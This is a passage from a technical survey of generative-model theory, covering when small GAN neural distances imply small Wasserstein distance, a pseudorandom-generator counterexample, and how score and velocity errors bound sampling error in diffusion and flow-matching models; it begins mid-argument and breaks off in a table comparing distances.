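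To compute log p(x), one runs the generator's layers backwards to recover the noise that produced x, takes the log density of that noise, and adds a correction for how much the generator stretches or compresses space near x. Part of this correction involves the determinants of the weight matrices, which take a lot of computation but don't depend on x, so a single constant in the last layer can represent their contribution. A network with at most ℓ + 1 layers and order ℓd² parameters can therefore compute the log density. One more layer subtracts one log density from another, so the discriminators have at most ℓ + 2 layers.

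Since the outputs are a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, they have the light tails that the inequality of Bobkov and Götze needs. If ε_train is the sampled neural distance that training reaches, the result is

W1(P, Q) ≤ C · √(ε_train + ε_gen), where ε_gen = √(d⁴ log n / (δ⁴ n)).

If training reduces ε_train to zero, the bound on W1 falls as n^(−1/4), apart from the logarithm, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data in any dimension. These networks can produce distributions with exponentially many modes, and by the theorem, a generator with a small neural distance to such a distribution covers most of its modes. This assumes that training finds such a generator, and Bai and colleagues leave open how to find one efficiently.

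Invertible networks produce distributions that fill the whole space. Images probably lie near a lower-dimensional surface, where KL is infinite unless the two surfaces coincide. Bai and colleagues therefore also treat injective generators, which have fewer noise dimensions than output dimensions but never map two noise vectors to the same output. They add Gaussian noise of width β to both distributions and define a smoothed distance

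d̃(P, Q) = min over β of √(d_F(P_β, Q_β) + β log(1/β)).

The Wasserstein distance W1 is at most a constant times d̃, and polynomially many examples are enough to estimate the neural distance in d̃. The reverse bound is weak. Apart from a polynomial factor in d and a tiny extra term, d̃ is at most W1^(1/6), so if W1 is one in a million, the bound guarantees only that d̃ is at most on the order of 0.1.

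### Tests on synthetic data

Bai and colleagues first trained Wasserstein GANs on points from a circle and from a spiral in the plane. The generator and discriminator each had two hidden layers of 50 units. At intervals, they held the generator fixed, trained a discriminator from scratch to estimate the neural distance, and compared the estimate with W1. Both were large after 500 steps and fell together as the samples approached the true curves. The circle and spiral do not meet the conditions of the theorems.

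In another experiment, the data came from a randomly chosen two-layer invertible network in ten dimensions. The trained generator had the same architecture, and the discriminator followed the theoretical design. The KL divergence started at about 10 to 30, and the best run brought it below 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 1 still allows a total variation of up to 0.71. Penalising the discriminator's gradient gave a lower KL and a lower newly estimated neural distance than restricting its weights.

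To remove the effect of generator training, they also compared pairs of generators that differed only by small random changes to the weights. The logarithms of the neural distance and of the summed KL divergences had a correlation of 0.73. With ordinary fully connected discriminators the correlation was 0.75, so the correlation here did not require the special discriminator design.

Bai and colleagues conjecture that GANs lack diversity on real data because of poor optimisation, not because the neural distance is too weak. They note that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's output from real data, which means the neural distance is not small. The experiments are consistent with this conjecture, but they were run under favourable conditions, since the dimension was low and, in the KL experiments, the true distribution belonged to the generator class. Earlier work found that training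 an invertible generator adversarially on real data makes the KL divergence very large. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that no invertible network generates such data.

### Small generators that no efficient network can detect

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, a small neural distance does not guarantee a small Wasserstein distance even when the discriminator is larger than the generator. They allowed discriminators of any polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant, while the generator had polynomial size and constant depth.

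The assumption concerns pseudorandom generators. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines one as a deterministic function that turns a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that the programs under consideration cannot distinguish from a truly random one. Cryptographic pseudorandom generators exist exactly when there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

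Chen and colleagues assume something stronger, that local pseudorandom generators exist. In these, each output bit depends on at most k bits of the seed, where k stays fixed as the seed gets longer. The generator must stretch m bits to at least m^c bits for some c above 1, and no polynomial-size circuit may distinguish its output from random bits with more than a negligible advantage. (Negligible means smaller than 1 over any polynomial in m, once m is large enough.)

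This produces a counterexample in which each bit is +1 or −1 and P is uniform on all strings of d bits. The generator G takes m random bits, with m less than d.

1. G is a simple neural network. Rectified linear units can compute any function of k bits with k layers and order k · 2^k units. Each output therefore needs a network of constant size, whose Lipschitz constant depends only on k.
2. G is far from P. It has at most 2^m possible outputs, so at least a fraction 1 − 2^(m−d) of P's mass lies elsewhere. Two different strings are at least 2 apart, which makes W1 at least 2(1 − 2^(m−d)).
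3. No polynomial-size Lipschitz network detects the difference. Suppose the average output of such a network differed noticeably between G and P. Then for some threshold, the probability of exceeding it would also differ noticeably. A polynomial-size circuit can check whether the network's output exceeds the threshold, so it would break the pseudorandom generator.

Locality keeps the network in step 1 simple. Chen and colleagues could have translated any pseudorandom generator into a neural network, but the network's Lipschitz constant might have grown exponentially with its depth. The generator would then have come from a richer class than the discriminators, which would have made the result less surprising.

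### From bits to continuous outputs

Real GANs output numbers, usually computed from Gaussian noise. To get numbers, Chen and colleagues group the output bits and read each group as a binary fraction. Ten random bits, for example, give a random multiple of 1/1,024, whose distribution is within a W1 distance of 1/1,024 of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Together, r such fractions give an approximately uniform point in the r-dimensional unit cube.

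Now suppose the target P is the output of some network H applied to uniform noise. The new generator applies H to the pseudorandom fractions instead. If a discriminator could distinguish this generator's output from P, then running H followed by that discriminator would distinguish the fractions from uniform noise, and hence the pseudorandom bits from truly random ones. The combined network still has polynomial size, so this would contradict the pseudorandomness of the bits.

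The new generator still has at most 2^m outputs, so it is far from P in W1 if P is what Chen and colleagues call diverse, meaning that every distribution on at most 2^m points is at least a constant W1 distance from P. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube is diverse. The output distribution of a random leaky rectified linear network is also diverse, with high probability, if each layer has at least 10 percent more units than the one before. A neural network could match this second target perfectly.

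The last step replaces the random input bits with Gaussian noise. For each input, two rectified linear units can compute a steep ramp that outputs −1 below −ξ, +1 above ξ, and intermediate values in between. With 50 inputs and ξ = 0.001, there is at most a 4 percent chance that at least one input falls between −ξ and ξ. A smaller ξ makes this chance as small as desired and changes W1 only slightly, but it increases the Lipschitz constant.

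The theorem compares exact distributions, so unlimited training data would not help. Making the discriminator exponentially large would help, because a network with one very wide hidden layer can approximate any Lipschitz function.

### A test with Goldreich's function

Chen and colleagues tried the construction with a candidate proposed by Oded Goldreich. For each output bit, it picks five input bits at random, once and for all, and computes

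x₁ · x₂ · x₃ · (x₄ AND x₅).

This is the smallest function of its kind for which cryptographers believe the construction is secure. Earlier researchers had proved that several large families of algorithms, including some based on linear algebra and on statistical queries, cannot break the construction.

In the experiment, the generator stretched 50-bit inputs to 200-bit outputs. Chen and colleagues trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, to distinguish these outputs from uniformly random strings. Throughout training, all four had a higher test loss than random guessing would give.

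The true W1 is large here. The 2^50 possible outputs are so sparse among the 2^200 strings that about 97 percent of strings differ from every output in at least 43 places. W1 is therefore at least 12, while two independent random strings are about 20 apart.

The failure of four discriminators does not prove that all discriminators of similar size would fail. The generator is also not secure with a 50-bit seed, because a computer cluster could try all 2^50 seeds (about 10^15) and check whether any produces a given string. The theorem describes what happens as the seed grows, when such a search soon becomes infeasible.

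### The link to circuit lower bounds

Chen and colleagues show that it would be very hard to prove, without cryptographic assumptions, that a particular generator escapes detection even by weak discriminators. Suppose someone constructed an explicit generator that turns m uniform random numbers into order m log m numbers, and proved that rectified linear networks of constant depth, and of size only slightly more than proportional to the number of outputs, cannot tell these from uniform noise. The proof would also show that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, settling an old question in complexity theory.

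TC⁰ consists of the problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a fixed number. NC¹ allows only ordinary two-input gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Two rectified linear units can simulate a threshold gate, so if rectified linear networks cannot distinguish a generator's output from the target distribution, threshold circuits cannot either, once the generator's inputs and outputs are converted to bits.

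Deciding whether a given string is a possible output of the generator is a problem in NP, because anyone who has the seed can easily verify that it produces the string. A small threshold circuit that solved this problem much better than chance, on an even mixture of random and generated strings, would tell the two kinds of string apart. The problem must therefore be hard for small threshold circuits. Earlier work had shown that hardness results only slightly better than the known ones would separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

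In 2022, Chen and colleagues noted that the best lower bound of this kind was barely more than linear and had stood for over two decades. Progress on other lower bounds has since been rapid. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and of a lower bound for matrix multiplication that he had thought would be not much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. An unconditional proof that some generator escapes detection may therefore be closer than it seemed in 2022.

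### Why the two results are consistent

The theorems of Bai et al. and Chen et al. apply to different generators. In the table, η is the exact neural distance, and the bounds omit constants that depend on the generator class.

| Generators | Discriminators | Bound on W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians in d dimensions | One rectified linear unit | √d · η |
| Mixtures of Gaussians | Differences of log densities | √η |
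| Invertible networks with ℓ layers | Networks with up to ℓ + 2 layers | √η |
| General networks of constant depth | All Lipschitz networks of polynomial size | None that tends to zero with η, if local pseudorandom generators exist |

The positive results for mixtures and invertible networks need a small network that can compute the log density. No such network exists for a pseudorandom generator. The generator assigns zero probability to every string it cannot produce, so a small network that computed its probabilities could recognise almost every truly random string, which would break the generator. Running the generator backwards to recover the seed would break it in the same way. Bai and colleagues anticipated the negative result when they remarked that arbitrary networks can probably implement pseudorandom functions, and they gave this as a reason for restricting the generators.

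*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) traces a related distinction, between evaluators and generators, to early work by Michael Kearns and colleagues on learning distributions. An evaluator computes the probability of a given example, while a generator produces examples. Either can be converted into the other with unlimited computing power, but when computing power is limited, a pseudorandom generator is easy to sample from and its probabilities are hard to evaluate.

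An ordinary GAN might turn 100 Gaussian numbers into 12,288 pixel values through layers of rectified linear units. Such a network is not invertible, and its design doesn't ensure that it is injective, so the theorems of Bai and colleagues may not apply to it. The theorem of Chen and colleagues shows only that, for some networks of this general kind, a small neural distance does not imply a small Wasserstein distance.

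The negative theorem could also fail because its assumption is false. In October 2026, AI models refuted another hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables. A faster-than-exponential algorithm doesn't rule out local pseudorandom generators, because breaking those would take a circuit of polynomial size, but the refutation shows that a hardness assumption can be false even after people have believed it for 27 years.

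### Whether such generators arise in training

Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce their generator. They suggest that gradient-based training may favour better-behaved networks, and that a theory of training could use this to avoid their counterexample. This is plausible, because the construction needs each output to combine a few inputs in a very specific way and nothing in the training objective specifically rewards that, but it hasn't been proved yet. If training did reach such a generator, an efficient discriminator would provide almost no signal for improving it.

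The available evidence suggests that trained GANs often have errors that new discriminators can detect but training has failed to remove. The pseudorandom construction becomes more relevant as models improve and discriminators start to fail. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) uses classifiers to test whether generated images match real ones, and acknowledges that accuracy of about 50 percent for several classifiers is only a hint that the distributions are equal. On Goldreich's function, four classifiers did no better than chance although W1 was large.

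### Whether undetectable error matters

If no efficient program can tell Q from P, a large W1 may not matter to a user with an ordinary computer. Chen and colleagues suggest that closeness in W1 may be too strong a goal. Any polynomial-time application would work equally well with either distribution, since otherwise the application itself would serve as a discriminator. Arora and colleagues make a similar point about human viewers. If the visual cortex is comparable to a network of moderate size, a small neural distance is enough in principle to make images look realistic.

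This argument is much stronger for pseudorandom generators than for the replayed list. A discriminator scores one example at a time, but a user can collect many and look for repeats. With a list of 100 million outputs, about 12,000 draws have an even chance of containing a repeat. The 50-bit generator from the experiment would need about 40 million draws, which is feasible. A generator with a 256-bit seed would need about 2^128. For a secure generator, no other efficient test on many examples works either, because using t examples increases a circuit's advantage by at most a factor of t.

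Rare events are a more practical concern. Suppose the neural distance is 0.01 over all the tests a hospital could run on generated scans. Then every property these tests can check has the right frequency to within one percentage point, but a disease that appears in one scan in a thousand could be missing altogether. The theorem of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem because its advantage is negligible, but a distance measured on real data is never that small.

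A developer who adopts indistinguishability as the goal also has to choose the tests and find a model that passes them. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient method for a related problem, in which the model predicts the distribution of an outcome and the prediction is checked against a class of tests fixed in advance. Earlier methods handled only yes-or-no outcomes or checked the tests one by one, which made very large classes impractical. The new method also handles numbers, categories and vectors, and processes the data as they arrive. Its guarantee applies to the chosen tests, so a user who later needs a different test has to check whether the original class covers it.

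## What the training loss of diffusion and flow models guarantees

Diffusion and flow models are trained by regression at each noise level, without comparing generated samples with real ones as GAN training does. Any guarantee about the distance between P and Q therefore requires a theorem that bounds this distance using the regression error. For diffusion samplers, the bound on total variation has a short proof and is fairly tight. The bound on W2 can multiply the regression error by an exponentially large factor. For flow models that add no noise while sampling, a small regression error may not limit the total variation at all.

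### The score error

The forward process gradually turns data into noise. At time t, it shrinks a real example x₀ and adds Gaussian noise z:

x_t = e^(−t) · x₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · z.

Let P_t be the distribution of x_t. P_0 is the data distribution, and P_t approaches the standard Gaussian as t grows. The process stops at a time T, the horizon. Reversing it requires the score s_t, the gradient of the log density of P_t. To go back from time t to time t − h, the sampler computes

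x ← x + h · (x + 2s_t(x)) + √(2h) · (fresh Gaussian noise).

With the exact score, infinitely small steps and a starting point drawn from P_T, the outputs would follow P exactly.

A network learns the score by predicting z from x_t. The best prediction is the average of z given x_t, and the score is minus this average divided by √(1 − e^(−2t)). If ẑ is the network's prediction, its expected loss splits into two parts:

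E|ẑ − z|² = E|ẑ − E[z | x_t]|² + E|z − E[z | x_t]|².

The second part does not depend on the network, and its value is unknown for real data, so the minimum of the loss is also unknown, as in maximum likelihood. The first part, divided by 1 − e^(−2t), is the score error, the average squared difference between the learned and the true score over P_t. At t = 0.0001 this division multiplies the prediction error by 5,000, so small mistakes at very low noise levels become large score errors. Partly for this reason, samplers often stop slightly before t = 0.

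Let ε² be an upper bound on the score error at every time between 0 and T. This error is measured against the true score of P_t, so a network that has memorised the training examples can have a large ε despite a low training loss. The theorems below take ε as given.

### From score error to total variation

We can see how the score error affects the output by comparing two samplers that both start from P_T, one using the true score and the other using the learned score ŝ.

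1. Let both samplers take one short step from the same point. Each adds Gaussian noise of variance 2h per coordinate, but the centres of the two Gaussians are 2h · |ŝ − s| apart. The KL divergence between them is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance, which is h · |ŝ − s|². These divergences add up over the steps, so the KL divergence between the two whole sampling paths is the integral of the score error over time, at most ε²T. Girsanov's theorem proves this in continuous time.
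2. Pinsker's inequality turns the KL divergence into a total variation between the paths of at most ε√(T/2).
3. Any event that concerns the final sample also concerns the path that led to it. The total variation between the final samples therefore cannot exceed that between the paths.

The first step averages over the true path, whose position at time t follows P_t. The training loss also averages the error over P_t, so the argument needs no further assumption about where the learned sampler goes.

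Real samplers also start from a standard Gaussian Γ instead of P_T and take a finite number of steps N. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, summarise earlier work in a bound with one term for each source of error. Up to a constant factor, TV(P, Q) is at most

e^(−T) · √KL(P‖Γ) + poly(d, T)/N + ε√T,

where poly(d, T) is a polynomial in the dimension and the horizon. The first term comes from the wrong starting distribution and the second from the finite steps. More computation can shrink the second, but a longer horizon shrinks the first while raising the third.

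For example, let P be a Gaussian with variance 2 in each of 12,288 dimensions. KL(P‖Γ) is then about 1,885, and a horizon of 8.4 brings the first term below 0.01. The score term is ε√(8.4/2), or about 2ε, so ε must be at most 0.044 to keep the total below 0.1, ignoring the error from finite steps. The factor of 2 makes little difference, but ε² is the sum of the squared errors in all 12,288 coordinates. An ε of 0.044 therefore allows an error of only 0.0004 in each coordinate, where the score itself typically has a size between 0.7 and 1.

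If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, KL(P‖Γ) is infinite and the score grows without limit as t approaches zero. Stopping at a small positive time τ avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only the slightly noisy distribution P_τ. It can't extend to P in total variation, because the total variation between P and any output with a density is 1.

### Errors that fade before the end

The bound on whole paths may overstate the error in the final sample, because later steps can correct an early mistake. Giapitzakis and colleagues therefore bound the error separately for each test statistic, a function f of the final sample with values between 0 and 1. Total variation is the largest such error over all f.

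Let f_t(x) be the expected value of f for the clean example, given that its noisy version at time t is x. A mistake at time t matters only if it moves the sample to a place where f_t is different, so the gradient of f_t measures how sensitive f is to errors at that time. Apart from the starting error,

|E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| ≤ 2ε · ∫ √(E|∇f_t|²) dt + ε²T.

As noise erases information about the original example, the variance of f_t falls at a rate of exactly 2E|∇f_t|². The variance is at most 1/4 at the start, so the integral of E|∇f_t|² is at most 1/8. If the sensitivity were spread evenly over the horizon, the first term would be ε√(T/2), the same as in the path bound. But if the variance falls quickly, only a short stretch of the path matters.

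How quickly it falls depends on a constant C_f. To define it, reweight P slightly by multiplying its density at each x by 1 + δ(f(x) − E_P[f]), and measure the W2 distance between P and the reweighted distribution. For small δ, the squared distance is C_f · δ² · Var(f). (In developing the proofs, Giapitzakis and colleagues asked an AI model for a condition that would make sense for any distribution, and it came up with one version of this definition.) They prove that the variance of f_t is at most e^(−2t) · max(C_f, 1) · Var(f), which leads to their main theorem. If C_f is at least 1 and η is the total variation between P_T and the actual starting distribution, then

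|E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| ≤ η + 2ε√(1 + log C_f) + ε²T.

Suppose half the data are pictures of cats and half are dogs, in two clusters separated by an empty gap. If f is 1 for bright pictures, and equally many cats and dogs are bright, the reweighting only moves mass a short way, from dark cats to bright cats and from dark dogs to bright dogs, so C_f is small. If f is 1 for cats, the reweighting moves a mass of δ/4 across the gap. The squared distance is then proportional to δ instead of δ², which makes C_f infinite.

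More generally, let P be a mixture of clusters that each satisfy a Poincaré inequality with constant K, meaning that the variance of any smooth function within a cluster is at most K times its average squared gradient there. For a Gaussian cluster, K is the largest variance in any direction. Giapitzakis and colleagues prove that C_f is at most K for every f that has the same average in all the clusters, however far apart the clusters are. The overall average of such an f doesn't depend on how weight is split between the clusters. The theorem doesn't give the same guarantee for the weights themselves, which fits reports that image models produce convincing pictures in the wrong class proportions.

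The numerical gain over the path bound is modest. Ignoring the term ε²T, the new bound is smaller only if T exceeds 8(1 + log C_f). With a horizon of T = 8.4 and C_f = 1, the two bounds are almost equal. The theorem is more useful for showing which errors accumulate. Its proof also gives a stronger bound for rare properties, with a leading term of 4ε√((1 + log C_f) · Var(f)). For a property that appears in one example in a thousand, with C_f = 1, this term is about 0.13ε instead of 2ε.

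The theorem also requires a bound on the score error at every time, whereas the path bound uses only the error's integral over time. Minimising the average error over noise levels may leave large errors at a few levels. Giapitzakis and colleagues think a bound on the average is probably too weak to improve on the path bound.

### The best possible bound in total variation

If P as a whole satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant K, then C_f is at most K for every f, and the theorem becomes a bound on total variation. K is huge or infinite when P has separated clusters, but noise soon merges them. For data within a ball of radius R, the noisy distribution has a Poincaré constant of at most 2 after time 1 + log R. Errors made at higher noise levels mostly fade, so the score term becomes ε√(1 + log R), up to a constant, plus the smaller term in ε²T. Even the error in the weights of distant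 clusters therefore builds up only over a time that grows logarithmically with R.

Giapitzakis and colleagues also show that the logarithm of K cannot be removed. They construct two Gaussians whose variances along successive coordinates are 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to K. In each of these coordinates, one mean is ε/2 standard deviations above zero and the other is ε/2 below. The learned score is that of a third Gaussian with the same variances and mean zero.

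The score error is at most ε² for both distributions at every time. A wrong mean in a coordinate with variance λ affects the score mainly when e^(2t) is close to λ. Before then, the coordinate's large variance keeps the effect small, and afterwards the data has shrunk so much that the effect is negligible. Only a few coordinates therefore contribute to the score error at a time, but all of them contribute to the total variation. With ε = 0.1, one coordinate gives a total variation of 0.04 between the two Gaussians, and twenty coordinates, with variances up to 524,288, give 0.18. The learned score does not determine which Gaussian is the true one, so the output of a sampler that uses only this score must have a total variation of at least 0.09 from one of them.

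In general, the total variation between the two distributions is at least a constant times ε√min(d, log K), until it approaches 1. An idealised method nearly matches this bound. It searches for any distribution whose Poincaré constant is at most K and whose scores are within the allowed error at every time, and its total variation error is of order ε√(1 + log K). Nobody knows how to do this search efficiently, but when ε is small the ordinary diffusion sampler has almost the same guarantee. The lower bound is for total variation, which covers all events, so it does not show that statistics whose average is the same in every cluster must accumulate error at this rate.

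### Wasserstein bounds from paired trajectories

A W2 bound has to limit how far the wrong samples are from the right ones, as well as the probability of error. Most proofs pair each trajectory from the true sampler with one from the learned sampler, give both the same random noise, and track the distance between them.

Beyler and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*, do this for data in a ball of radius R. Their forward process adds noise of variance t without shrinking the data. They analyse both the usual noisy sampler and a deterministic one, which follows half the score and adds no noise after the start. In one step of length h, the noisy sampler can multiply the distance between two nearby trajectories by up to

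1 + h · (R²/t² − 1/t).

When t is above R², this factor is less than 1 and the trajectories move closer together, but below R² they can move apart. The exponential constants come from multiplying the factors from a large T down to a stopping time τ, which gives about (τ/T) · e^(R²/τ). For the deterministic sampler, the result is √(τ/T) · e^(R²/(2τ)).

The factor e^(R²/(2τ)) is enormous for images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all 64 by 64 colour images lie within a distance R of about 55 from mid-grey. Stopping at a noise level of 0.1 means τ = 0.01, which makes the factor about e^153,600.

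The growth rate is correct for the worst pair of trajectories, but the bound assumes it for every pair. If the data are the two points −1 and 1, two trajectories that start very close together on either side of zero can end at different data points. Suppose the deterministic sampler uses the exact score, with T = 100 and τ = 0.01, and all its starting points are off by 0.01. Then only about 0.04 percent of the pairs end at different data points. The true W2 error is about 0.04, while the worst-case factor gives a bound of about 5 × 10^17.

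Better assumptions about P can reduce the exponential factor. Koike (2026), in *Wasserstein bounds for denoising diffusion probabilistic models via the Föllmer process*, replaces the ball with a limit L(t) on how strongly the score can push nearby points apart. The error then grows by a factor of e^(∫L(t) dt), which stays moderate for densities close to a single bell shape but is still exponentially large for well-separated clusters. For an even mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and centres 2a apart, Koike's formula gives √2 · e^(2a²), which is about 7 × 10^21 when a = 5.

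Koike removes it entirely for log-concave data. Such data have no separated clusters, though their tails may be heavier than a Gaussian's. The factor then depends on how much of the original signal is left at the start of sampling. If the signal is 0.0001 of the total variance and the score error has its expected size at each noise level, the factor is about 290 times a universal constant. This result uses the score error at the points the learned sampler visits, but training does not minimise that error.

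Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, allows a rougher density, the product of a strongly log-concave function and a factor whose logarithm is Hölder continuous. (Strongly log-concave means that the logarithm curves downwards at least as much as that of some Gaussian, and Hölder continuity limits how sharply the second factor can vary.) Up to logarithms, the W2 error is at most a constant times

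√d/N + the integral of the root mean squared error over time.

The constant does not depend on the dimension d or on how widely the data are spread. It can still be exponential in the parameters that describe the shape of the density, but d does not enter the exponent even when typical draws are at a distance of order √d from the centre. The theorem applies to both diffusion and flow models, with their error measured on the true noisy data.

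The table compares how much the score error can grow. It leaves out the errors from starting, stopping and taking finite steps. The rows use slightly different time scales.

| Result | Assumption on the data | Factor multiplying the score error |
|---|---|---|
| Path bound, for TV | P has a finite KL divergence from Γ | √(T/2) |
| Beyler and Bach, deterministic sampler | Ball of radius R | √(2τT) · e^(R²/(2τ)) |
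| Beyler and Bach, noisy sampler | Ball of radius R | 2τ · log(2T/τ) · e^(R²/τ) |
| Koike, general | Score pushes points apart at a rate of at most L(t) | Order e^(∫L(t) dt) |
| Koike, log-concave | Log-concave density | Order 1/√(share of signal at the start) |
| Stéphanovitch | Strongly log-concave density times a Hölder factor | Independent of dimension, exponential in the shape parameters |

### Rare trajectories that run away

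A theorem that bounds W2 using the score error on the true noisy data, which is the error measured in training, also needs an assumption about the learned score. Beyler and Bach assume that the learned score pushes nearby trajectories apart no faster than the true score can. Training does not enforce this, and they show what can go wrong without it.

Suppose a learned score equals the true score plus an error term α|x|x. A small enough α makes the average error as small as desired, because the noisy data rarely take large values. But if a trajectory starts far out, the error term pushes it further out, where the term is larger. Beyler and Bach prove that the deterministic sampler then reaches infinity in finite time with positive probability.

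For example, suppose all the data are at zero in one dimension, T is 100 and α is 0.0003. The root mean squared score error never exceeds 0.052. Solving the equation shows that a trajectory diverges to infinity only if it starts more than about 10 standard deviations from the centre, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−23). These trajectories add almost nothing to the total variation, but they make W2 infinite. With finite steps the outputs stay finite, but their average squared size grows without limit as the steps get smaller. Beyler and Bach prove this only for the deterministic sampler and conjecture that the noisy one can behave the same way.

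This is also why a bound in total variation does not bound W2 on an unbounded space. The sampler's outputs can be unbounded even if the data are bounded. For images, a simple remedy is to clip every output pixel to the allowed range. Clipping leaves the real data unchanged and cannot increase the total variation, and the earlier bound of D · √TV on W2 then applies, where D is the diameter of the space. This bound isn't tight, but it contains no exponential. Koike notes that such arguments control the error only for the projected samples (here, the clipped ones), not for the original ones.

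Koike also gives a condition under which the original samples inherit a bound. If the learned score pushes nearby points apart at a rate of at most L(t), and an additional limit holds on how strongly it pulls them together, then the sampler's output Q has light tails and satisfies

W2(P_τ, Q) ≤ 2e^(∫L(t) dt) · √KL(P_τ‖Q).

The KL bound from Girsanov's theorem therefore gives a W2 bound, apart from the error from stopping at τ. This avoids a separate analysis of paired trajectories, but the conversion reintroduces the exponential factor.

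### Velocity errors in flow matching

In flow matching, time runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the data. The simplest version draws a noise point z and a real example x₁, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the velocity x₁ − z. Many lines pass near the same point, so the network learns their average velocity u_t(x). As in diffusion training, the squared loss equals the network's mean squared error in predicting u_t(x) plus a constant that does not depend on the network.

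Sampling then follows the learned velocity v_t without adding noise, so Girsanov's theorem does not help. In the single-step calculation, the KL divergence was the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance of the noise. Without noise, the variance is zero, so any difference in velocity makes the divergence infinite.

The earlier example of the rippled density 1 + cos(2πkx) on the interval from 0 to 1 shows that this isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose both noise and data are uniform on the interval and the correct flow leaves every point where it is. To create the ripples, a learned flow only has to move each point towards the nearest crest by at most 1/(2πk). With 100 ripples, the velocity error is never more than 0.0016 and the squared error is at most 0.0000025, but the total variation distance from the data is still 0.318.

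The density depends on how strongly the flow squeezes points together or spreads them apart. The divergence of the velocity measures this by adding up the slope of each velocity component along its own coordinate. Along a moving point's path, the log density falls at a rate equal to the divergence. A tiny velocity error can have steep slopes, so it can still change the density a lot.

A sampler that adds noise blurs such fine ripples. *Diffusion Flow Matching* (Gentiloni Silveri, Durmus and Conforti, 2026) studies a version of flow matching with random paths and noisy sampling. Here ε² is the average squared error of the learned drift, the noisy sampler's counterpart of the velocity. The paper bounds KL(P‖Q) by a constant times ε² plus an error from the finite steps. The bound has no divergence term, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most of order ε once the steps are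 small enough.

However, the theorem requires an extremely large number of steps. The bound on the step error grows as the cube of the dimension d, which improves on the fourth power in earlier work. Reducing it to ε² takes at least about d³/ε² steps. In 12,288 dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10^14, ignoring constants. Practical samplers run for far fewer steps, so the theorem explains why noise helps but doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a model in use.

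### Training on the divergence as well

Huang, Transue and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence*, derive an equation for the difference between the true density p_t and the learned one. The learned flow carries existing errors along, while the mismatch between u and v keeps adding new ones. Integrating the new errors over time gives a bound on the total variation at any time, including the end:

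TV ≤ ½ · E|∇·(u − v) + (u − v) · ∇log p_t|.

Here ∇· is the divergence, and the average is over time and over the true distribution at each time. The first term can be large no matter how small the velocity error is. The second is small when the velocity error is small, except where the score is very large. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a model with a divergence error doesn't always have a large total variation distance, but some do, as in the ripples example.

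The divergence of the true velocity is unknown, so Huang and colleagues compute the same expression for the path that leads to each training example. They prove that its average is at least as large as the original expression, so half of this average also bounds the total variation. This bound usually stays above zero even for the correct velocity, because the individual paths differ from their average. Positive and negative terms in the expression can also cancel, so minimising it alone may not produce an accurate velocity. The final training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary flow matching loss and the new term, with weights found by trial and error.

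The table compares ordinary flow matching with the combined loss. Lower is better in every row. The Lorenz system is a chaotic model of convection, and the FitzHugh–Nagumo system is a model of a nerve cell. The last two rows are for videos of human motion and of a robot arm.

| Task and measure | Flow matching | With divergence term |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional Gaussian mixture, TV | 0.0945 | 0.0587 |
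| Sequences of categories, TV | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Lorenz trajectories, TV | 0.0348 | 0.0306 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo trajectories with a spike, TV | 0.2164 | 0.1168 |
| CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, FID | 6.35 | 5.62 |
| KTH video, Fréchet video distance | 180 | 155.5 |
| BAIR video, Fréchet video distance | 146 | 123 |

The Gaussian mixture tests the theorem most directly because its true density is known. Adding the new term reduced the total variation there by more than a third. The largest improvement was on nerve-cell trajectories with a spike, where ordinary flow matching did much worse than a diffusion model (0.2164 against 0.1192). With the new term, flow matching reached 0.1168, slightly better than the diffusion model.

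The new term worsened one result, for Lorenz trajectories that stay on one side of the attractor. Huang and colleagues compared the generated distribution of the quantity that defines this event with the true distribution. The KL divergence rose from 0.2560 to 0.3045 with the new term, although they describe the method as consistently better. The new loss targets total variation, and they leave control of KL to future work.

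The new term also takes more computation. A training step took 0.16 seconds instead of 0.10 on the sequences of categories, and 0.27 instead of 0.18 on the human-motion videos. On the robot videos, training took 36 hours instead of 25 and used 35 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. Training ordinary flow matching for 36 hours might have given some of the same improvement on the robot videos.

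## What each distance costs to compute and whether gradient descent can follow it

Diffusion and flow models never compute a distance between P and Q during training, because their loss is a squared error. GAN training has to approximate one at every step and then compute how to change the generator to reduce it. The table compares five distances on these two tasks, for n samples of continuous data in d dimensions.

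| Distance | What a program needs | Arithmetic | Sampling error | Gradient for the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | Both densities | n evaluations of each density | 1/√n with both densities; without them, sampled TV stays at 1 | Zero while the supports do not overlap |
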